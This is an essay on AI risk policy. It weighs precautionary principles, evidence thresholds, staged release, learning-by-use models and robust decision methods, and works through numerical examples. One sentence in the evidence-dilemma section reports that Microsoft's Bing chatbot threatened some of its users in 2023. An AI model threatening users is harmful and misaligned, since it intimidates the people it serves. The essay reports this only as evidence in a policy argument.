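Steel accepts that values influence scientific methods, provided they never override the pursuit of truth. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that if scientists and regulators are both cautious, they will count the same harm two or three times. Suppose the testers think the chance of danger is 1 per cent but report 3 per cent to be on the safe side. The board's threshold of 2 per cent already allows for how much harm a missed danger could do, so the board would restrict a model it would have released had it known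 the testers' real estimate. The board can avoid this by asking the testers for their best estimate and being cautious only when it decides.

### The parts of the precautionary principle

Laws and treaties rarely quantify how bad an error would be. Many rely on a precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces partly to the failures of earlier regulators. Those regulators often ignored possible hazards, such as asbestos, because there was no proof that they caused disease. By the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

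The precautionary principle has many versions, and Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), admits it is notoriously hard to define. He offers a three-part template: if a possible harm is bad enough and the evidence linking it to an activity is good enough, decision-makers should take a stated precaution. Governments adopted a well-known version as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration in 1992, and scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed another in 2006. Taleb, Read and colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), defend a very strict version for a narrow class of cases.

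| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and let those who propose the activity bear the burden of proof |
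| Gardiner | Outcomes that people cannot accept | A realistic threat of unknown probability | Choose the option with the best worst case |
| Taleb and colleagues | Irreversible ruin of a whole system | A suspected risk, without near-certainty of safety | Do not go ahead |

Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a government may not use uncertainty as an excuse to delay a measure, but it can still decide that the measure costs too much. The Wingspread version is more demanding because it covers lesser harms and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

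Gardiner's remedy is maximin, which on its own would make the board hold back even a model that could cure a common cancer. Gardiner avoids this by applying the rule only under conditions taken from the philosopher John Rawls. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, the options that the rule rejects must have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic, and people must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. People care a lot about a cure for cancer, so the board would not have to follow the rule in that case. It might have to if the only benefit were a slightly better chatbot. Gardiner thinks arguments about climate policy are mostly about whether these conditions hold, and the same seems true of arguments about AI.

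### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues would leave most decisions to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They reserve the principle for "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and from which it cannot recover, such as human extinction. Their main argument concerns repetition. If an action carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, taking it once may look reasonable, but then taking it again looks just as reasonable. The chance of ruin after n such actions is:

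1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each action carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent after 10,000 actions and 95 per cent after 30,000, and it approaches certainty as the number of actions grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. They add that we cannot rely on evidence here, because the first clear evidence of ruin would arrive too late.

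The argument gives a good reason for a society to add up its risks instead of judging each release alone. But the total risk approaches certainty only if the risk of each release stays high enough. If the first release carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 1 in 5,000. The risk of each AI release could rise because developers are building more capable models, or it could fall if they get better at making them safe.

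Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This makes risky options hard to compare, because a 1-in-10 chance of ruin and a 1-in-a-billion chance have the same expected loss, though any sensible person would prefer the smaller chance. They advise changing the options until none can lead to ruin. This is good advice when possible, but a company cannot follow it if ruin might also come from a rival's model.

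Taleb and colleagues decide which risks belong in this class by asking how far harm could spread, not how likely it is. By that test, a wrong drug dose is a matter for ordinary risk management, while a fault in a model that runs inside thousands of products might not be. But a popular operating system also runs on computers everywhere, and few people think it threatens humanity. The test can show that harm would spread if it occurred, but not that ruinous harm is realistic. Taleb and colleagues call for severe limits on genetically modified crops but regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited, and many people would rank those two risks in the opposite order.

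### Does the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argued in *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who approves a new drug too quickly may expose patients to side effects, and one who delays it may let patients die for lack of treatment. If any possible harm rules out an option, the regulator is forbidden to do either. Sunstein thought that people who find the principle helpful notice some of the risks and overlook others.

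It can be unclear which option is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example by Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Officials can add iron acetate to it, but the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail because the lake will die anyway. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5.

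| Option | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst outcome is −12 and the treatment's is −17. Under minimax regret, the treatment is better, because its largest regret is 5 and that of doing nothing is 7. Supporters of precaution have defended both rules. A government might face a similar choice about an AI model that finds flaws in software. Releasing it could help hospitals repair their systems, or help criminals attack them first.

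Steel answers Sunstein's charge with a requirement he calls proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means that it should recommend cheaper precautions over costlier ones. Steel uses climate policy as an example. If the principle is about preventing catastrophes, it supports cutting emissions, because many millions of people could suffer severely from climate change. It does not also forbid cutting them, because a carbon tax would lower global output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which is not a catastrophe. Steel's reviewer objects that he never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare one that affects health with one that affects the economy. The objection is fair, although the climate example doesn't seem to depend on a precise definition.

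The consistency test is harder to pass with AI. Suppose the board adopts the rule "avoid any option that could conceivably kill a million people". Releasing the model could do so, but so could holding it back, if the model would have helped to stop an epidemic. The board can restore consistency by requiring better evidence, such as a mechanism that someone has partly tested. A successful simulated attack on a power grid would then count, unlike a story with no tested steps. The board can then apply the rule, but only because it no longer treats a mere possibility as enough.

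*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) makes a more technical objection. It offers two proofs that no version of the principle can satisfy certain reasonable conditions on rational choice when a decision may have fatal outcomes. Suppose the principle requires the option with the lowest chance of a fatal outcome, whatever else is at stake. Then a useless model with a 1-in-1,000,001 chance of causing a fatal accident must be chosen over an extremely useful one with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. This requirement conflicts with Peterson's Archimedean condition, which says roughly that a small enough change in the chance of a fatal outcome can be balanced by changes in the chances of other outcomes.

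In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem challenged the premises of Peterson's proofs, though not their logic, in the same journal. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), he argued that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty was not general enough, that his account of the principle was inadequate, and that the Archimedean condition fails if some outcomes cannot be traded against others at all. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem was not persuaded, and responded with *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

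Peterson's proofs count against the view that reducing the chance of death takes absolute priority over everything else. They do not apply to the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which allows governments to weigh costs, and Peterson grants that his theorems do not make the principle irrelevant. Someone who refuses all trade-offs can avoid the proofs by rejecting the Archimedean condition, but must explain why people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to work.

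### Precaution and its costs in AI policy

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use the precautionary principle to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They say that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally agree that the chance is not zero. They hold that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity's existence as well as to the environment. States also have a duty under human rights law to protect life. They argue that these duties together require states to reduce the risk of extinction before anyone has proved it. They observe that laws such as the European Union's AI Act do not directly confront that risk.

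The weak point in Druzin and colleagues' argument is how little evidence they require. Almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, so a duty triggered by any non-zero chance of extinction would apply to many activities, and possibly to banning them too. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but this doesn't show how likely the researchers thought it was. The argument is more convincing if the duty is only to take cost-effective measures, as in the Rio version of the precautionary principle. A state could meet that duty by testing models and preparing for emergencies, without banning anything. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

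Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposing case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify government limits on what companies may release. They argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, if it burdens companies because of what criminals might do with their products, or if officials impose it by emergency order instead of through normal lawmaking.

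They support this with the history of encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared that criminals would communicate out of reach of the police. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Officials could foresee criminal uses of encryption much more easily than these benefits. People are therefore likely to underestimate the benefits lost to a needless restriction, and so to set the formula's threshold too low.

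Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather spend money on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. Hospitals and schools could use AI to find weaknesses in their own computers, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully. These measures would help even if the threat did not come from AI.

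If a restriction gains only a few months, the threshold for imposing it should be higher, as it was for a restriction that stopped only a fifth of the harm. But a few months can matter a lot if defenders use them to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could provide such time. Their alternative, resilience, also depends on coordination by the American government, which they describe as bad at it. Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, and is much weaker against the ruin that worries Taleb and colleagues.

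In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. An article from Homeland Security News Wire responds that this is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. It also objects to the way extinction dominates arguments about restricting AI. Once people consider extinction, almost any harm from restricting AI looks tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

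That demand is sound as a rule about belief, but not as a rule about action. For someone who starts with a 1-in-10,000 probability that such a takeover will happen, reaching 50 per cent would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. If a 2 per cent probability is enough to justify a restriction, the evidence would need to be only about 200 times more likely, and the person taking the precaution would still think the claim was probably false. The severity of a takeover is a good reason to lower the threshold for restricting a system, but not a reason to consider a takeover more probable.

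The article's own example, the wartime calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, supports precaution more than waiting. The scientists demanded extraordinary evidence of safety, rather than asking those who feared a disaster to prove that it would happen.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who accept all of this still have to decide when the evidence is good enough. They face the "evidence dilemma" mentioned earlier, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until the harm has happened. Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Much of the difficulty is that good studies take time. The biology trial described earlier tested chatbots from mid-2025, and by the time its results came out in 2026, companies had replaced them with more capable ones. A government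 that always waited for such trials would be basing its rules on evidence about outdated models.

Many politicians and researchers have called for "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, and he and several members of Congress objected that it addressed future harms that nobody had observed. Martin Casado, a technology investor, argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani wrote, also in 2024, that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

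Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of what there is to know. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Subtle bias gets less attention from researchers than openly prejudiced answers because it is harder to measure. Companies that regulation would affect also fund much of the research.

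A good record can mislead as well. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and that this record made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine clean flights cannot rule out a failure rate of 28 per cent, so they were not strong evidence of safety.

### Tobacco, oil and the demand for proof

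Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier ones from tobacco and fossil-fuel interests. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

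The comparison shows that an industry can use uncertainty as an excuse, but it does not show that anyone is doing so now. By 1965 several large studies had found far higher rates of lung cancer among smokers, so the demand for more evidence was a refusal to accept the evidence that existed. No comparable evidence exists for an AI catastrophe. Green's "always" is also too strong, since patients are better off when regulators demand proof that medicines work. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one movement.

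The precedents are more useful as a warning about who controls the evidence. Tobacco companies knew things about their products that regulators did not, and AI companies are in a similar position. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers in documents that an opponent could later use in court. American courts have held internal documents about known risks against companies, including the carmaker Ford. A company's lawyers may therefore have good reason to prefer that it not record the risks it finds, unless the law requires it to.

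### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because those would reduce the ignorance.

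The error-cost formula supports reporting requirements, within limits. Suppose a requirement costs 0.05 when the model turns out to be harmless, compared with 1 for a restriction, and that officials who read the reports prevent a tenth of the harm from dangerous models, which is 5 on the same scale. The requirement is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.05 / (0.05 + 5), or about 1 per cent. This is less evidence than a fully effective restriction would need, even though the requirement prevents only a tenth as much harm. If officials never acted on the reports, the requirement would prevent no harm and no amount of evidence could justify it.

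Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals of this kind.

| Purpose | What governments would set up or require |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | An AI governance institute |
| Knowing what exists | Registration of frontier systems; their intended uses and basic facts; the computing resources developers use |
| Knowing the risks | Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks; records of security measures and of shutdown procedures |
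| Learning from use | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Holding developers to account | Access to the documents for officials and, in edited form, the public; power for courts to compare a developer's practices with its rivals'; protection for whistleblowers |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals and partly adopted five. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, that of having a government institute. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements.

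Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that these duties would burden developers. They answer that the leading companies have already promised to do many of these things. That answer is weaker for a small company that has promised nothing, although most of the goals apply only to frontier systems. The second objection is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. They seem right about honest reports, but a government could also use a registration system to control what companies publish. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of gradual expansion of power.

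Casper and colleagues defend one crude tool, applying rules to any model whose training exceeds a set cost or amount of computing power. They concede critics' objection that neither is a good measure of danger, but argue that when the only duty is to register, a badly chosen threshold causes, at worst, some unnecessary paperwork. The same error would matter much more if exceeding the threshold meant a ban.

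### Where the sides agree

The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor worked together in the writing group for the report by Bengio and colleagues. Members of Bommasani's original group have since warned, as Casper and colleagues do, that the tobacco and oil industries used inconclusive evidence to prevent action. They now recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith, because companies' terms of use often forbid such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as points of agreement, and complain in the Knight Institute essay that the American federal government has not acted on them.

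Both sides can also support defences that would be worth having without AI, such as better computer security in hospitals. If the danger from AI turns out to be small, little is wasted, because the security still protects hospitals against ordinary criminals.

People still disagree about whether a government should limit what companies may release before anyone has shown serious harm. Those who think missing a danger would be very bad, and who expect limits to work, will accept weak evidence. Those who fear losing large benefits, or expect copies of a restricted model to appear within months, will want much stronger evidence. Further research on the model could bring their probability estimates closer together but would not resolve their difference in values.

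They may still be able to agree in advance on what to do if particular evidence appears. Suppose one director puts the chance that the board's model is dangerous at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. With the original threshold of one in six, both would release it. They then agree to commission an independent test with a possible result that is 30 times likelier if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. If that result appears, the first director's estimate rises to about 23 per cent and the second's to about 77 per cent, so both would vote to restrict the model. They can therefore write down their rule before the test without settling whose estimate is right. Some developers have adopted a more cautious version, adding safeguards if tests cannot rule out a danger.

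## Should a society wait for more knowledge, or release and learn?

Even if the directors agree in advance how they will respond to an independent test, they still have to decide whether to hold the model back until the result arrives or release it and learn from what happens. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore.

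Suppose the board is planning for two years. The model is benign with probability 0.9, and a benign model earns 10 in each year of full release. Otherwise, a full release causes a single loss of 100. Here is what four plans are worth:

Release now: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 8

Wait a year and learn the truth: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Wait a year and learn nothing: 0

Release to a tenth of customers and learn the truth: 0.9 × (1 + 10) + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.9

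If the board waits and learns nothing, it faces the same odds a year later with only one year of earnings left. A release would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the board would never release the model.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that people who overlook the chance to learn can take an irreversible step too soon. An analyst who compares only releasing now, worth 8, with never releasing, worth 0, recommends a release. But releasing now gives up the chance to decide next year with better information, which is worth 9 here. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting to learn "quasi-option value". It can justify postponing an irreversible step even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

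Waiting is worthwhile only if the board learns something from it. If a year of research had an even chance of revealing the truth, waiting would be worth only 4.5. Waiting is better than releasing now only if that chance is above eight in nine. If the company could limit the loss to less than 90, releasing now would be better than even a wait that was certain to reveal the truth.

Anyone who proposes a pause should say what people will learn during it. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models partly did this by asking laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. Without such work, the pause would only have postponed the same decision.

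### Does knowledge come with time or with use?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI if the harm might be irreversible. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning. The damage is greater if the technology is more capable.

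Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, no matter how many sectors have switched. A sector should switch when:

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value lost in that case

In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be stuck with it, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Their formula gives the following results.

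| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. After the early years, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. One reason is that a more capable technology would do more damage. Another is that when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, a technology that improves faster should instead spread faster.

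Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a tool for spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, or more simply by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it seemed safer. Either policy requires some idea of which sectors are dangerous.

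The dates in the table are not very reliable. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser harms, and they ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. In the example with slower growth, no sector would switch for about 18 years, but actual adoption has been much faster. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. The comparison is rough, though, because a firm that uses a chatbot for its emails can easily stop.

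Gans (2024) changed the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his main model, people discover harm only by using AI, and more use makes them more likely to notice it. He compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and people value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. If AI is harmful, it also does damage of 50 per period. A laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of finding the harm if it exists. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period. It is calculated from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript rather than the printed thresholds, because one of those thresholds has the wrong sign.

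| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| 21% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance that AI is unsafe is 21 per cent, adoption brings an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period (10 − 0.21 × 50). Adoption is still worthwhile if people learn from use and can stop, because there is a 79 per cent chance that they will find AI safe and gain 10 in the second period. If they cannot stop, partial adoption is better, because people can learn from it without committing everyone. If laboratory tests can show whether AI is safe without anyone adopting it, irreversibility becomes a reason to wait.

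The two models differ mainly in where knowledge comes from, and which source works depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can measure how often an AI system gives a wrong drug dose, but not how pupils will study after several years with AI, because that depends on how teachers, parents and examiners respond. Gans himself warns that laboratories may detect only direct effects when a technology interacts with human behaviour.

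But Gans also assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period. In practice, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagreed about AI's effects on young workers. The argument for adopting quickly to learn is therefore strongest for harms that appear soon, have an obvious cause and can be undone. It is weak for slow social changes, even though researchers cannot study those in a laboratory either.

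Learning about a harm is also of little use if there is no alternative to switch to. Gans describes how military priorities shaped the choice of nuclear reactor designs, at the expense of designs that might have been safer. He suggests that governments fund research into several types of AI, so that another is available if the dominant type proves harmful.

### What makes a release a responsible experiment?

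In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone intended one. He lists 16 conditions for conducting these experiments responsibly.

Several of the conditions concern learning and limiting harm. Release should be the only reasonable way to get the knowledge, so the board should first run every useful laboratory test it can. Someone must monitor the results and be able and willing to stop. The company should contain the risks, expand in deliberate steps, and avoid locking society into the technology or weakening its ability to recover. The remaining conditions concern benefits, responsibility, consent and fairness.

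A company could meet most of the conditions about learning and harm by releasing a model in stages from its own servers. If it published the model's parameters, it would be unable to stop the experiment and so could not meet most of them. Even when the model stays on its servers, the company controls only part of what makes a release reversible. If a hospital dismisses its radiologists after buying an AI system, for example, the company can't reverse the dismissals by withdrawing the system.

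The early stages of a release must also include enough users, of enough different kinds, for the company to learn from them. If the model seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, the rule of three implies that a first stage needs about 30,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case. If all 30,000 are programmers, the company will learn very little about the model's effects on schoolchildren.

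A regulator may not know how or how fast a company learns about the dangers of its own technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the rule with the best worst-case result across every way the company might learn. They found that this rule can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experimentation. They compare it to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products within limits set by officials. Their result helps a regulator who cannot see inside a company, but the regulator still has to decide which research counts as risky.

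### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision making, a method developed largely by researchers at RAND, is designed for deep uncertainty. The analyst starts with possible policies and looks for the futures in which each one fails, rather than following the usual approach of predicting the future and then picking the best policy for it.

Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI system that reads scans, with a doctor checking each result. Without AI, doctors miss 3 serious findings in every 1,000 scans. Nobody knows whether the AI system will miss 2, 5 or 10. The share of those misses that doctors will catch is also unknown. It could be 90, 60 or 30 per cent, because doctors may pay less attention as they come to trust the system.

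The ministry's analysts first list the two policies, keeping AI out and using it on every scan. They then work out the result of each policy in all nine combinations. For example, if the AI misses 10 findings and doctors catch 60 per cent of them, 4 are still missed. A real study would use a computer simulation and thousands of combinations.

Next, the analysts look for what the failures have in common. AI does worse than doctors alone in three of the nine cases, and in all three it misses at least 5 findings and doctors catch no more than 60 per cent of them. The ministry could therefore revise the policy by secretly adding scans with known findings that the AI's report leaves out, to keep the doctors alert. Suppose this guarantees that doctors catch at least 80 per cent of the AI's misses, but takes up time, leading to 0.3 more missed findings per 1,000 scans.

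The analysts then run the revised policy on the same cases. The table compares how many findings per 1,000 scans are still missed under the original and revised policies.

| Findings the AI misses | Doctors would catch 90% | Doctors would catch 60% | Doctors would catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 2.0 / 1.3 | 3.5 / 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 / 1.3 | 4.0 / 2.3 | 7.0 / 2.3 |

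The revised policy beats doctors alone in every case. Compared with the original policy, it is slightly worse if doctors would have been attentive anyway, and much better if they would not. The analysts consider probabilities only at this stage. Suppose the AI misses 10 findings, and doctors would catch either 90 or 30 per cent of them. The revised policy is better than the original if the probability that doctors would catch only 30 per cent is above 6 per cent. Ministers may agree that the probability is above 6 per cent even if they could never agree on an exact figure.

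Analysts define "robust" differently. Some call a policy robust if it gives up a little of the best possible result to depend less on its assumptions. Others call it robust if it compares well with the alternatives in most futures, which they may measure by regret, or if it keeps options open. These definitions can favour different policies, so analysts should state which one they use.

Planners have used the method for rivers, energy and transport. In Sacramento, they tested a 2016 transport plan against 10,000 simulated futures with different petrol prices, vehicles and travel habits.

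Testing many futures can give false comfort, however, because all of them come from the same few ideas. In the nine cases above, the AI's miss rate stays constant. If a faulty update made the system miss 50 findings per 1,000 in every hospital overnight, the revised policy would leave 10.3 missed, more than three times as many as doctors alone would miss. Running 10,000 combinations of the original two quantities would not have exposed this weakness. To find it, the analysts would have had to think of such a failure themselves or ask someone who had.

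### Plans with triggers

In an adaptive plan, officials write rules for changing course before they know whether they will need them. Britain's Environment Agency wrote such a plan for London's flood defences. It links future measures to indicators such as sea level, so engineers can bring work forward if the sea rises faster than expected, or delay it if the rise is slower.

The health ministry could decide now that if a hospital's doctors catch fewer than 80 of 100 planted findings in any quarter, they must read each scan before seeing the AI's report. Once the hospital has spent money on the system, its managers will have reasons to dismiss one bad quarter as an exception, and a rule fixed in advance makes that harder. The rule also partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because officials commit themselves while change is still easy.

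Triggers are hard to set well. Doctors who catch 85 per cent of planted findings on average will, by chance, catch fewer than 80 out of 100 in about one of every fifteen quarters. Over five years, their hospital has more than a two-in-three chance of setting off the trigger at least once. Lowering the trigger from 80 to 70 would prevent most false alarms, but it would also let a real decline go on for longer.

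Officials also have to allow for the time a response takes. If the number of harmful incidents doubles every month and withdrawing a system takes four months, the number will grow 16-fold between the trigger and the end of the withdrawal. The trigger must therefore be set at a sixteenth of the level society is willing to tolerate.

A trigger can be useful even when nobody knows the cause of a problem. A government might agree to subsidise training for beginners if junior hiring in some occupation fell by a fifth. It would not have to wait for economists to determine whether AI or remote work was responsible if the subsidy would help in either case.

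### Have analysts used these methods for AI?

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-article series on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends these methods to AI governance researchers. The first article introduces the methods, and the second discusses how to apply them to AI. The series proposes simulating people, institutions and technology together, and searching for policies that serve several goals at once. It is unclear whether anyone has yet applied every step, from listing policies to comparing revised ones, to a real decision about deploying a frontier system.

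The main obstacle is building the simulation. Water planners have decades of rainfall and river-flow records, and they broadly agree on how water moves. Nobody has a comparable model of how a frontier system would affect crime, employment and public debate at the same time. Analysts can run several competing models side by side, which is useful where economists disagree, but if every model is mostly guesswork, the results will mainly reflect the modellers' assumptions.

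The method therefore seems more promising for narrower questions, such as how hospitals should supervise AI or how quickly a bank should let it approve payments, because analysts can measure some of the quantities and have many policies to choose from. Starting with the decision whether to release a general-purpose model at all would be much harder. Even for that decision, a list of the conditions under which each policy fails could help a board, without any simulation.

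### Making harm smaller at any probability

Policymakers can also try to make society less vulnerable to harm without first deciding which harms are likely. OECD's post describes a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to adapt as knowledge improves. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) similarly proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and contrasts this goal with waiting to see what happens.

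*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps, and adaptation measures act on the other three.

A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can make this harder by hiding its staff's contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Training staff to recognise such emails and limiting how many employees can access secret files are forms of defence. Planting misleading documents among the real ones, so that a thief gains less from stealing them, is an example of remedy.

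Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important as AI becomes cheaper to develop. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, officials who rely on restrictions alone have to supervise more developers. Adaptation also avoids limiting what legitimate users can do with AI. If developers remove knowledge of viruses from a model to stop terrorists, they also make the model less useful to medical students.

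Measures such as better defences and recovery plans reduce harm however likely it is. Suppose a country faces an unknown number of AI-assisted attacks each year, a fifth of them succeed, and each success costs $5 million. If better defences halve the share of attacks that succeed, and better recovery plans halve the cost of each success, total losses fall by three quarters, whether there are 10 attacks or 1,000.

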